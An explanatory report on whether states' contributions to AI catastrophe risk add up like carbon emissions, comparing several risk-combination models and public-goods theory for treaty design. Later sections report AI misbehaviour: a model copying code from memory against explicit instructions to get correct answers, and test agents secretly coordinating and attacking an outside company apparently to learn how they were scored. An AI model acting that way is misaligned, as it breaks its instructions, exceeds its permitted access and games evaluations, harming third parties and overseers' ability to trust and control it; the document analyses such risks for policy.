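# Whether states' contributions to AI catastrophe risk are additive

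## What additive risk means and why emissions come close to it

States' contributions to risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are additive if the total risk to the world is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on only one state's conduct. This matters for any treaty that would place heavier duties on the states that create more risk. If contributions are additive, each state's share is its own amount in the sum. Otherwise, two reasonable ways of calculating a share can give different answers, and negotiators need another reason to choose one.

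AI catastrophe risk is the probability, over a stated period, that AI development or use causes mass death or a comparable irreversible loss worldwide. Such catastrophes could include a system escaping its developers' control and doing harm on that scale, or someone starting a pandemic with a pathogen designed with a model's help. Biased hiring software and fatal self-driving car crashes are serious but don't count, because a single government can deal with them at home.

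Companies build many of the most advanced AI systems, but this report assigns risk to states because treaties bind states, and a state can license the developers on its territory, inspect their data centres and punish them. A state's own risk is the probability that its AI programme, including both private and government laboratories, would cause a catastrophe if no other programme existed. Some cases are hard to assign to a single state, such as a firm with data centres in several countries. Emissions accounts have the same problem. Enting's lecture slides, *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change*, divide twentieth-century warming among regions of the world but show fuel used in international shipping and aviation separately.

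Negotiators could use the shares to set limits, for example on the computing power each state's developers may use to train models, with the deepest cuts where the share is largest. They could also ask for payments in proportion to the shares, to fund a common inspectorate or safety research, and send inspectors more often to states with larger shares.

Climate law already has a principle along these lines, common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but carry different amounts of it. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, traces it to the 1992 Rio Declaration, which bases it on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation". The United Nations climate convention of the same year and the 2015 Paris Agreement both include the principle and add "and respective capabilities", so a state's means count too. There was a long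 and bitter dispute over whether past emissions count, because the operative articles of the two treaties do not mention them. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice counted them, listing "historical and current contributions to cumulative GHG emissions" among the grounds for treating states differently, along with their capabilities and national circumstances. Rajamani considers this a real advance, though she finds no compelling support for it in the treaty texts and notes that the court left the principle's legal status vague.

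The principle makes contribution one ground for heavier duties but includes no method for measuring it, so an AI treaty would still need one. Measuring contributions is fairly easy for carbon dioxide because warming is close to additive.

### The definition as a formula

A risk function is the rule that turns what every state does into the total probability of catastrophe. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the conduct of n states, meaning how much AI development each one does and how carefully, and R for the total. The risk function is additive if

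R(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + rₙ(xₙ)

where each term rᵢ depends on the conduct of state i and on nothing else, and equals zero for a state with no programme.

The formula's strictest requirement is that each state's term depends only on that state's own activity. A state's marginal contribution is the fall in total risk if that state stopped and the others stayed as specified. Under the formula, stopping state i removes its term and leaves the others unchanged, so its marginal contribution is rᵢ(xᵢ) no matter what the others are doing. If the fall in risk from stopping one programme depends on who else has a programme, the function is not additive. For example, if developers in one country skip safety tests because a foreign rival is close behind them, part of the risk comes from the two programmes together and can't be captured by a single state's term.

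Risk can be additive under this definition even if a unit of activity is more dangerous in some states than in others. Two states could train the same number of models, one carefully and one not, and contribute very different amounts of risk, and the total could still be the sum of their contributions. Carbon dioxide also meets a stricter condition, since a tonne has about the same effect whoever emits it.

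### Why carbon dioxide comes close

The IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, reaffirmed in its Sixth Assessment Report (2021) that warming rises almost in a straight line with cumulative emissions of carbon dioxide, that is, with everything people have emitted since the nineteenth century. Its best estimate is 0.45°C for each 1,000 gigatonnes (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes), with a likely range from 0.27°C to 0.63°C. In symbols, if E₁, …, Eₙ are the cumulative emissions of n states and k is the warming per gigatonne,

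T = k × (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

Multiplying out the bracket gives one term per state, so the function is additive. Where a tonne of carbon dioxide is emitted matters little because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere. When it is emitted also matters little, because a substantial fraction stays there for centuries.

The straight line is somewhat lucky, because it comes from curved relationships that roughly cancel. In the sample code on Enting's slides, the heating effect of carbon dioxide grows with the logarithm of its concentration, so each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before. Other parts of the system curve the opposite way, with oceans and forests taking up a smaller fraction of emissions as the total grows.

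The United States, for example, has emitted 542 gigatonnes since 1850 out of a world total of 2,651, according to Evans (2026) in *World's biggest historic polluter*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief. At 0.45°C per 1,000 gigatonnes, that comes to about 0.24°C of warming out of 1.19°C, or 20.4%. Jones, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions of carbon dioxide*, used the same coefficient on data that end in 2021 and got 0.23°C and 20.9%. They describe their estimates as "explicitly additive", meaning that the national figures sum to the global one, and each country's fossil fuel and land use figures sum to its national one.

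The American share of warming is much more certain than the number of degrees it represents. Across the IPCC's likely range for k, American emissions account for between 0.15°C and 0.34°C of warming, but the share stays at 20.4% because k appears in both the national and the global figure and cancels. Negotiators can therefore agree on shares while scientists still disagree by a factor of two about the size of the effect. The same property would be very useful for AI, where estimates of the total risk differ by much more.

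### When marginal and average contributions agree

There are two obvious ways to compute a national share. One is the marginal contribution: take away a state's emissions and see how far the warming falls. The other is the average contribution, which divides the total among states in proportion to a measure of activity, here tonnes. Let E stand for the emissions of all states together. The marginal contribution of state i is

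kE − k(E − Eᵢ) = kEᵢ

and its average contribution is

(Eᵢ / E) × kE = kEᵢ

Emissions accounting is simple because the two are identical. An accountant needs only a record of tonnes, and does not have to model a world without the United States or decide whether to remove the United States before or after China.

The agreement between the average and marginal methods depends on the function being a straight line through zero. Suppose warming equaled the square of total emissions, and two states had emitted one unit each. Total warming would be 4. If either state had not emitted, it would be 1, so each state's marginal contribution is 3, and together they sum to 6, more than the total. The average method gives each state 2. With a curve that flattens out, the marginal contributions sum to less than the total. The line has to pass through zero because otherwise some warming would exist without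 any emissions, and the average method would attribute it to the emitters while the marginal method would not.

Methane shows that this agreement can fail even when the function is additive. Methane leaves the air within about a decade, so its warming effect depends mostly on recent changes in the emission rate and only a little on the cumulative total. The formula that Jones and colleagues use for methane keeps each country's term separate, so the national figures still add up, but warming is no longer proportional to tonnes. By their figures, China's net contribution from all three gases was slightly negative between 1866 and 1885 because its methane emissions had fallen, although it was still emitting methane every year. Dividing the warming in proportion to cumulative tonnes would have given China a positive share.

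### Where the climate departs from a sum

During the negotiations that led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed that each nation's target for cutting emissions be proportional to its share of responsibility for the greenhouse effect. The negotiators passed the idea to a technical body, and the protocol specified percentage cuts instead. Enting lists the questions the experts then faced: which quantity to measure the effect by, which years of emissions to count, and how to attribute nonlinear responses.

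The last of these is the one that bears on additivity. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, compared seven methods of dividing warming among regions. Once a climate model includes its non-linear effects, the methods give different answers. The differences were typically no more than a few percent, and they were greatest for regions whose emissions had followed an unusual course over time. Trudinger and Enting thought two of the seven best suited to the task. One was the marginal method, which in their usage multiplies a country's emissions in each year by the effect of one extra tonne in that year. (On a straight line this equals the marginal contribution as defined above, where all of a state's emissions disappear at once. On a curve it need not.)

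A few percent is small compared with the other disagreements. Trudinger and Enting found that the choice of method changed the shares about one fifth as much as the choice of model, gases and other assumptions did. In Jones and colleagues' figures, for example, counting methane and nitrous oxide along with carbon dioxide lowers the American share from 20.9% to 17.3% and raises China's from 11.5% to 12.3%. Another paper on the Brazilian proposal, *Calculating historical contributions to climate change* (2005), treats the use of a simplified linear system as a political choice. That seems right, but the choice makes little difference for carbon dioxide, because its effect is so close to linear.

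Tipping elements are a more serious exception. These are parts of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, that may start to change irreversibly once the temperature passes a threshold that nobody knows precisely. Melting ice exposes darker water, which absorbs more heat and melts more ice. The IPCC has high confidence that such abrupt responses cannot be ruled out. Close to a tipping point, each tonne of emissions no longer has the same effect, since the emissions that carry the system past the point make far more difference than those before them. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) gives this as a reason to move away from measures of responsibility based on cumulative emissions.

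They also object to additive measures on moral grounds. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, then on some views, including the legal theory of complicity, each is more than half as responsible as a lone killer would be, so their shares sum to more than 100%. This objection applies to adding up blame, and someone could accept it and still add up degrees of warming. It still matters for treaties, because delegates tend to hear a claim about their state's share of the risk as a claim about its guilt.

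The near-linear relation also covers only temperature. Heitzig and Hiller note that many of the impacts people care about are not proportional to emissions. Climate negotiators can still divide responsibility for warming, because temperature is a measurable step between emissions and harm. Negotiators on AI would have to divide the probability of the catastrophe itself. Computing power might serve as the counterpart of tonnes, but no measured coefficient, like the IPCC's 0.45°C, converts a unit of computing power into a probability.

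### Three states with an additive total

A small invented case makes it easier to compare ways of combining national risks. Three states, A, B and C, have AI programmes. Their activity, which one can think of as the computing power that their developers use, is 50, 30 and 20 units. Their own risks over the same period are 10%, 6% and 4%. If the risk function is additive, the total is

10% + 6% + 4% = 20%

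For simplicity, the example assumes that each unit of activity adds 0.2 percentage points of risk in all three states. Total risk is therefore proportional to total activity (0.2 × 100 units = 20 points), as is nearly the case for carbon dioxide, and the two methods give the same result.

| State | Activity (units) | Own risk | Marginal contribution | Average contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
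| A | 50 | 10% | 10 points | 10 points | 50% |
| B | 30 | 6% | 6 points | 6 points | 30% |
| C | 20 | 4% | 4 points | 4 points | 20% |
| Total | 100 | | 20 points | 20 points | 100% |

Under a treaty on the Brazilian pattern that aimed to halve the risk, A would cut its own risk by 5 percentage points, B by 3 and C by 2. All of this assumes that the states' own risks simply add, which probabilities can do only while they are small. Eleven states like A, at 10% each, would bring the total to 110%.

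## Choosing a model of how national risks combine

The sum of own risks can exceed 100%, as it did with the eleven states, because it counts some futures more than once. If two programmes would each cause a catastrophe in the same future, adding their own risks counts that future twice instead of once. The size of the correction depends on how often the failures would coincide. The programmes may also change each other's risk, in which case own risks alone don't determine the total.

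### Sums and independent risks

The sum R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, where rᵢ is the own risk of state i, is exact for probabilities only if no two programmes could fail in the same future. In a raffle with one prize, for example, three tickets give three times the chance of one, because two tickets can't both win. In a contrived AI example, A's safeguards would fail only if advanced systems resisted human control, and B's only if the systems obeyed anyone who used them, including terrorists. These conditions can't both be true, so the two risks add exactly. In the three-state example, the sum is 20%.

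Programmes with unrelated weaknesses need another formula. Two failures are independent if learning that one had happened would not change the probability of the other. The chance that every programme stays safe is then the product of their separate chances, and the total risk is whatever remains:

R = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

The same formula gives the chance that at least one of three houses in three different cities burns down this year. In AI, it would suit programmes with local dangers, such as a thief on the staff of one laboratory and a badly configured test at another. The probability that all three states in the example stay safe is 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.812, so the total risk is 18.8%.

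The missing 1.2 points are the overlaps. A and B would both fail in 0.6% of futures, A and C in 0.4%, and B and C in 0.24%. (Subtracting all of these takes away slightly too much, because it removes the futures in which all three fail once too often. Putting them back adds 0.02 points.)

For two programmes the overlap is r₁ × r₂, which shrinks much faster than the risks themselves. Small independent risks are therefore nearly additive and large ones are not:

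| Own risk of each of two states | Sum | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.99% |
| 10% | 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 60% | 51% |
| 50% | 100% | 75% |

Whether treaty negotiators can treat independent risks as additive depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. In an online discussion of a study by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths on reducing several catastrophic risks at once, Elga agreed with a reader that the difference between the sum and the independent total hardly matters when every risk is close to zero. The reader replied that 10% was already small enough. That is true for two or three states, but with eleven states at 10% each, the sum is 110% and the independent total is 68.6%. Multiplying the own risks in the three-state example by five gives a sum of 100% and an independent total of 72%.

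Independent risks of any size can also be added exactly if each is measured as −ln(1 − rᵢ), where ln is the natural logarithm. A then scores 0.105, B 0.062 and C 0.041, for a total of 0.208, which converts back to a combined risk of 18.8%. Negotiators would have to explain the logarithm to their parliaments, but they could in principle use these scores as they use tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### Shared causes and the worst performer

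Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. A's programme on its own would cause a catastrophe in 100 of them, B's in 60 and C's in 40. If no two of these failures ever fall in the same future, a catastrophe happens in 200 futures, which is the sum. If the failures are independent, some fall together by chance and the number is about 188. Now suppose that B and C would fail only in futures where A fails too. Their failures then add no new futures to A's 100, and the total is 10%. In general,

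R = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

In the worst-performer model, the total risk equals the risk from the single riskiest state. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city wall of uneven height, where the defence depends on the lowest point. Attackers who can climb a higher stretch can also climb the lowest one, so a higher stretch never fails unless the lowest one does too.

AI programmes could fail in this pattern if they all face the same difficulty and differ only in how much of it they can handle. Suppose developers everywhere train their systems in much the same way, and nobody knows how good those systems will be at hiding dangerous behaviour. A has the weakest tests, so any behaviour that gets past the tests in B or C would also get past A's. As long as A changes nothing, B and C could double their safety budgets or close their programmes without changing the total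 risk.

Real programmes would probably share some causes of failure and not others. Say there is a 2% chance of a flaw in a common training method that would defeat the safeguards of all three states, and that the rest of each state's own risk comes from separate causes. The world then escapes catastrophe with probability

0.98 × (0.90/0.98) × (0.94/0.98) × (0.96/0.98) = 0.846

and the total risk is 15.4%. (Each fraction is a state's chance of staying safe, given that there is no common flaw.)

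Shared causes, such as a flaw common to every laboratory, lower the total risk if each state's own risk is held fixed. They make it more likely that all the programmes fail together but less likely that at least one fails, and only the second probability matters if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. In practice, though, each state's own risk may not stay fixed. If every developer copies the same mistaken method, that can raise each state's own risk as well as the correlation between failures.

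Correlation between the programmes' failures can change the total risk only within limits. If a catastrophe happens exactly when at least one programme fails, and each programme fails as often as it would alone, the total is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of the individual risks. For the three states, that range is 10% to 20%. A total outside this range means that the programmes affect each other.

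### Risk that appears at a threshold

Threshold risk can exceed the sum of own risks, because programmes that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. If xᵢ is the activity of state i, T is the threshold and p is the risk beyond it, then

R = p if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, and R = 0 otherwise

For example, a footbridge can collapse under a crowd even though no single walker is heavy enough to break it. Research that AI developers publish and others build on might work the same way. Terrorists might be able to design a pandemic pathogen only once enough of this research is available, whichever countries it comes from.

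Suppose a 10% risk appears once combined activity reaches 60 units, or, in a second version, 45. (The own risks of 10%, 6% and 4% don't apply here, because a state below the threshold by itself has no own risk.) These are the groups of states that would reach each level:

| Active states | Combined activity | Reach 60 units? | Reach 45 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | No | Yes |
| B | 30 | No | No |
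| C | 20 | No | No |
| A and B | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | 50 | No | Yes |
| A, B and C | 100 | Yes | Yes |

If the threshold is 60 units, the risk appears when A and at least one other state are active. No state poses any risk on its own, but the total risk with all three active is 10%. The risk disappears if A stops, but doesn't change if only B or only C stops. If the threshold is 45 units, A can reach it alone, and so can B and C together, so no single state can remove the risk by stopping. The activity figures are the same in both cases, so an inspector who measured them perfectly but didn't know the threshold could not tell whether the risk would fall if A stopped.

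Uncertainty about the threshold can make the function additive again. If an analyst thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units, each unit of activity has the same chance of being the one that crosses it. Each unit therefore adds 0.1 percentage points to the expected risk, giving 5 points for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. The function is additive only if the uncertainty is spread evenly. For an analyst who is confident that the threshold lies between 55 and 65 units, the result is close to the first case in the table.

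### A leader who decides for everyone

Under leader-determined risk, what matters is how careful the first state to reach a dangerous capability is. If pᵢ is the probability that state i gets there first,

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Similarly, in a convoy in thick fog, everyone follows the tail lights ahead, so whether the cars end up in a ditch depends mostly on the driver in front. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies AI's long-term effects, gives a reason to think AI risk might also depend mostly on the leader. The first system far beyond human abilities, or the people controlling it, might be able to reshape the world as they wished. If so, a state that built this system safely could stop the others from causing a catastrophe later.

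If each state's chance of being first is proportional to its activity, the total in the example is

0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 4% = 7.6%

This is lower than A's own risk, which correlation alone could not produce. The difference comes from futures in which B or C arrives first and prevents A from failing.

The formula is not additive, although it looks like a sum, because the states' chances of being first have to total 100%. If C stops, A's chance rises to 62.5% and B's to 37.5%, and the total risk rises to 8.5%. C's own programme carries a 4% risk, but the world is still safer with it because C might beat a more reckless state. Governments that want to justify their own programmes would find this argument convenient, but it fails if a slower state can still cause a catastrophe after a careful one has arrived first.

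### Own risks that depend on rivals

So far each state's own risk has been a fixed number. With a race effect, one state's development makes another take more risk, much as a taxi driver may drive faster when a competitor is heading for the same passenger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that racing for powerful AI may go against countries' shared interests if it means cutting corners on risk management.

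To model this, let x₁, …, xₙ measure only the amount of development in each state, and let the care that developers take depend on their rivals. Each state's risk is then a function of everyone's activity:

R = r₁(x₁, …, xₙ) + r₂(x₁, …, xₙ) + … + rₙ(x₁, …, xₙ)

Suppose pressure from each active rival adds one percentage point to a state's risk. With all three states active, A's risk is 12%, B's is 8% and C's is 6%, for a total of 26%. If C stops, A's risk falls to 11% and B's to 7%, so the total falls by 8 points to 18%, although C's risk without rivals would be only 4%. Of the other four points, two come from the pressure A and B had put on C, and two from the pressure C had put on them. An analyst could also use the same one-point increases in the formula for independent risks instead of adding the states' risks.

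A state's activity can respond to its rivals too. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) discusses "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move to places with lighter rules. If A tightened its rules and a third of its activity moved to B, A's contribution to the risk would fall and B's would rise. The total might rise or fall, depending on how careful B was.

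### The same choices in the theory of public goods

Economists developed a similar set of models for public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped supply them and without leaving less for others. Avoiding an AI catastrophe is a public good for states. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of each person's contribution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it, as when everyone is trying to win a single prize that would benefit the whole community.

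These rules also affect incentives. Hirshleifer showed that undersupply is less severe under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and more severe under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, using groups in which people contributed one after another, and their results strongly confirmed it. One reason is that someone who skimps on a weak link lowers their own protection too, whereas under the best-shot rule they can wait for somebody else to contribute.

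Varian applied the three rules to the reliability of computer systems, which is closer to AI risk. He first combines people's efforts into one quantity F, using the sum, the minimum or the maximum, and then converts F into a probability P(F) that the system works. Because P flattens out as F grows, the probability is not additive even when the efforts are. The parties to a treaty could therefore add up national spending on safety correctly and still not know how many percentage points of risk each state's spending had removed. Varian also found that, when people's costs differ, adding more people makes a system more reliable under the total-effort rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. If AI safety follows the weakest-link rule, the spread of advanced development to more states raises the risk even if most of them are careful.

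The economist Scott Barrett extended the three rules to goods that states supply to each other. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) uses cuts in greenhouse gases as the example of summation and the invention of the polio vaccines as the example of best shot. Disease eradication is a weakest-link good, because it fails if even one country doesn't eliminate the disease. Barrett also calls it a binary good, meaning that states either supply it or don't, and threshold risk is all-or-nothing in the same way.

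Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) uses the names single best effort, weakest link and aggregate effort, and has separate chapters on mutual restraint and coordination. Mutual restraint means that states refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and coordination means that they adopt a common standard. Anomaly's review of the book (2009) describes the first three types as a spectrum from goods that need one country's effort to goods that need every country's. Climate policy lies in the middle, since it can succeed without tiny emitters such as Monaco.

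Mutual restraint does not fit on that spectrum, because it describes what states must do without giving a rule for combining their contributions. In the 2006 chapter, Barrett's example of a gain from mutual restraint is the protection of the ozone layer, which he also classes as a summation good. Each country may be better off if all of them ban the harmful chemicals, and better off still if all the others do while it keeps using some. States in an AI race could have the same temptation, with each preferring that its rivals test carefully while it hurries. The correspondence between Barrett's types and the risk functions is therefore loose in places:

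| Risk function | Total for the three states | Closest type of public good |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20% | Aggregate effort |
| Independent risks | 18.8% | Aggregate effort, if the risks are small |
| Worst performer | 10% | Weakest link |
| Threshold at 45 or 60 units | 10% | Aggregate effort towards a binary good |
| Leader-determined | 7.6% | Single best effort, if the leader is also careful |
| Own risks raised by rivals | 26% | Mutual restraint |

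The condition on the leader matters because a single best effort normally means the best effort at supplying the good. In asteroid defence, the country that tries hardest is trying to stop the asteroid, which protects everyone. But the state that tries hardest to build powerful AI may not be the one that tries hardest to make it safe.

### How the typology has fared with AI

AI Impacts applied Barrett's types to "friendly AI", meaning superintelligent AI that is safe and benefits all of humanity. It assumed that governments would lead the development, but acknowledged that they were not doing so in 2016. It split the problem in two. Stopping a country from seizing the benefits for itself requires mutual restraint, because every government able to do so would have to hold back. The technical problem of making such a system safe is, "in isolation", a single best effort problem like asteroid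 defence, and some country would probably make a serious attempt to solve it. But AI Impacts also expected that fear of falling behind could start a race in which states put speed ahead of safety. A state might then lack the time to solve the technical problem or to use another state's solution.

Blomquist and colleagues use three of Barrett's types and leave out mutual restraint. They treat common standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort that needs broad participation. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are a weakest-link problem, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Breakthroughs in methods such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) are a single best shot, because other states could adopt them once someone had made them.

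The two analyses agree about technical research, but AI Impacts has no weakest-link category for AI, probably because it was considering a few governments competing to build the first superintelligence, while Blomquist and colleagues were looking for safety measures that many jurisdictions could adopt. Blomquist and colleagues do discuss racing, and describe a prisoner's dilemma in which states neglect safety because they fear that competitors will put their resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage instead. This is close to Barrett's mutual restraint, so the absence of mutual restraint from their list looks like a gap.

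They are also unsure how well the three types fit, and they present them as parts of one strategy without choosing between them. Much safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so sharing a breakthrough could speed up dangerous development elsewhere, and a state might keep it secret to stay ahead. In either case, one state's best shot would protect the others less than the term implies. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, also leaves open how far a good outcome depends on a single actor or on many.

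The main limitation of both analyses for measuring national contributions is that they classify safety work rather than the risk itself. Research can be a single best shot even when the risk depends on the worst performer. If C discovers a reliable way to control advanced systems and A refuses to use it, A's own risk remains at 10%.

### Questions for choosing a function

An analyst should choose a function separately for each route to catastrophe, because a stolen pathogen design and a system that escapes its developers may not follow the same one. Four questions narrow the choice:

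- Can one programme's failure harm everyone? If it can, the sum, the independence formula and the worst-performer function are all possible. If the danger needs the combined activity of several states, a threshold fits better.
- Are the causes of failure shared? Separate causes point to independence, and to a near-sum if the risks are small. Shared causes pull the total down towards the highest own risk.
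- Does a second developer add danger? It may add roughly its own risk, as under independence, or nothing at all if it would fail only where the first one does. If it adds more than its own risk, there is a race effect or a threshold.
- Does one state's caution protect the rest? It can if the cautious state is likely to be first and able to restrain the others, or if they adopt its methods. Otherwise the careless states stay as dangerous as they were.

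The independence formula is a reasonable starting point for the theft of an AI model that can help design a pathogen, unless the laboratories all depend on the same vulnerable software. One theft could be enough to harm everyone, and security failures at different laboratories would mostly have separate causes. A second developer gives thieves another target, and strong security at one laboratory does not protect the others.

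A system that escapes its developers is harder to classify. One escape could again be enough to cause a catastrophe, but similar training methods would mean that the causes of escape are partly shared, so the total risk would be closer to that of the riskiest state alone. A second developer might raise the total by making the first hurry, and a careful leader might lower it by protecting everyone else. An analyst can't tell whether either would happen without evidence about how AI developers behave and what the first dangerous systems could do.

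## Finding out whether the most capable or the most reckless developer sets the risk

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can fit a risk function to data the way climate scientists fit warming to emissions. The available evidence is indirect. Incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control give some idea of how many developers it takes for something to go wrong. Measurements of how far the weaker developers lag behind the leaders indicate how long a dangerous capability stays in a few hands. On this evidence, different hazards call for different risk functions:

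| Hazard | Best-supported risk function | Whose conduct matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of a frontier system | Between independent risks and the worst performer | The few states with the most capable developers |
| Misuse of released models | Worst performer | The least careful state that has the capability |
| Accidents in ordinary use | Independent risks, nearly additive while small | Every state, in proportion to its use of AI |
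| Slow accumulation of harm | A sum of harms, with a threshold for collapse | Every state |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a reason for treating hazards separately. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and argue that each rests on different assumptions, so that someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the others. (One of the five, a preventive war to stop a rival from building powerful AI, is missing from the table because it depends on how states react to each other.)

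### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is one sudden, overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe grows out of smaller harms, normally discussed as ethical or social problems, that build up until they pass "critical thresholds". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how repeated disruptions could leave societies less stable and less able to respond, until one breakdown led to others and recovery became impossible.

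Accumulative risk is the closest of the hazards to being additive, because one small harm doesn't make another redundant. If criminals use state A's models for fraud while propagandists use state B's models to spread false news, the total strain on courts and elections is roughly the sum of the strain from each, and a third state's models would add to it. By contrast, if a system escapes in A and ends civilisation, a second escape in B adds no further harm.

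The probability of collapse may not be additive, even if the strain on institutions is. The thresholds Kasirzadeh describes make accumulative risk partly a threshold risk, and threshold risk is close to additive only if the analyst has very little idea where the threshold lies. If each disruption also leaves institutions less able to absorb the next one, later harms do more damage than earlier ones, and a state's marginal contribution is larger than its average contribution.

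Accounting for past harms would also be difficult. Societies repair some kinds of damage within a few years, so those harms would fade as methane does, while others might last like carbon dioxide. Fraud, lost jobs and distrust of elections also have no common unit like the tonne. An analyst could defend a sum as a rough model of accumulative risk, but would have to choose the weights.

### Accidents in ordinary use

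Accidents in ordinary use are unintended failures in systems that people rely on for everyday work, such as writing software or managing a power grid. Most would be much too small to count as catastrophes, though they could add to accumulated harm.

Some evidence suggests that capable systems break rules to finish their work. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI), and explicitly told it not to reproduce code from memory. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. Irregular warned that anyone who judged the model by its answers alone would miss this.

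If each accident has its own trigger, the chance of a serious one grows with the number of systems in use, wherever they are. National risks would then be independent, and nearly additive while they are small. They would not be independent if thousands of organisations in many countries depended on the same model, because one flaw could make all their systems fail at once. In that case the state that regulates the model's developer has more influence on the risk than the states whose hospitals and banks use it.

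### Loss of control and the most capable developers

A system that escapes its developers can do worldwide harm only if it is very capable, and few companies can build such systems. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies. Training the largest models takes huge data centres and a regular supply of the latest chips. Many steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

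These companies are concentrated in two countries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. In its May 2026 table, models from the American companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta score highest, followed by models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI had not authorised the attack, and found only about a week later that its own agents were probably responsible. An independent review published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about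 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim of the attack seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

The hundreds of agents involved all belonged to one developer in one country. This counts against the idea that loss of control is a threshold risk to which several states must contribute, since one programme was enough to harm an outside organisation. OpenAI is a leading developer, so the incident also shows that great capability doesn't guarantee good control. However, the harm was far from catastrophic, and an analyst has to assume that a more capable system could fail similarly with much worse results.

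The incident is less useful for judging whether different states' programmes would fail in the same futures. The failure of so many agents together suggests that one developer's systems share weaknesses, but these agents were in contact with each other, and agents from rival companies might behave differently. The main argument for shared causes is still that developers everywhere use similar training methods, which is why loss of control seems to lie between independent risks and worst-performer risk.

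Some people would expect loss of control to be leader-determined instead, meaning that the first state to build a dangerous system settles the outcome for everyone else. The July incident is not evidence either way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. A lead of a few months also seems like little time to secure the whole world against other countries' systems. But if AI systems begin to speed up AI research dramatically, that lead could become very large. The leader-determined function therefore deserves some weight, but it needs stronger assumptions than the others.

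### Misuse and the least careful developer

A developer can keep a model closed, running it on its own computers for customers to use, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that publishing the weights is irreversible because the developer can't get back the copies that users share. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers, ban those who misuse it, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model.

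Misuse of released models fits the worst-performer function well. Terrorists looking for help with a pathogen would use whichever suitable model was easiest to get. If developers in one state publish such a model, strict controls on equally capable models elsewhere give no protection. Releasing a second such model also adds little risk once the first is available.

A reckless developer can release only the capabilities it has, so the risk from misuse depends on how long the less careful developers take to catch up with the leaders. The measured lags are months long. If they were ten years, the leaders' conduct would matter most for a long time.

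### How quickly capabilities spread

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available. It then found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better, and counted the days since. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

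Epoch AI's rule for catching up is lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

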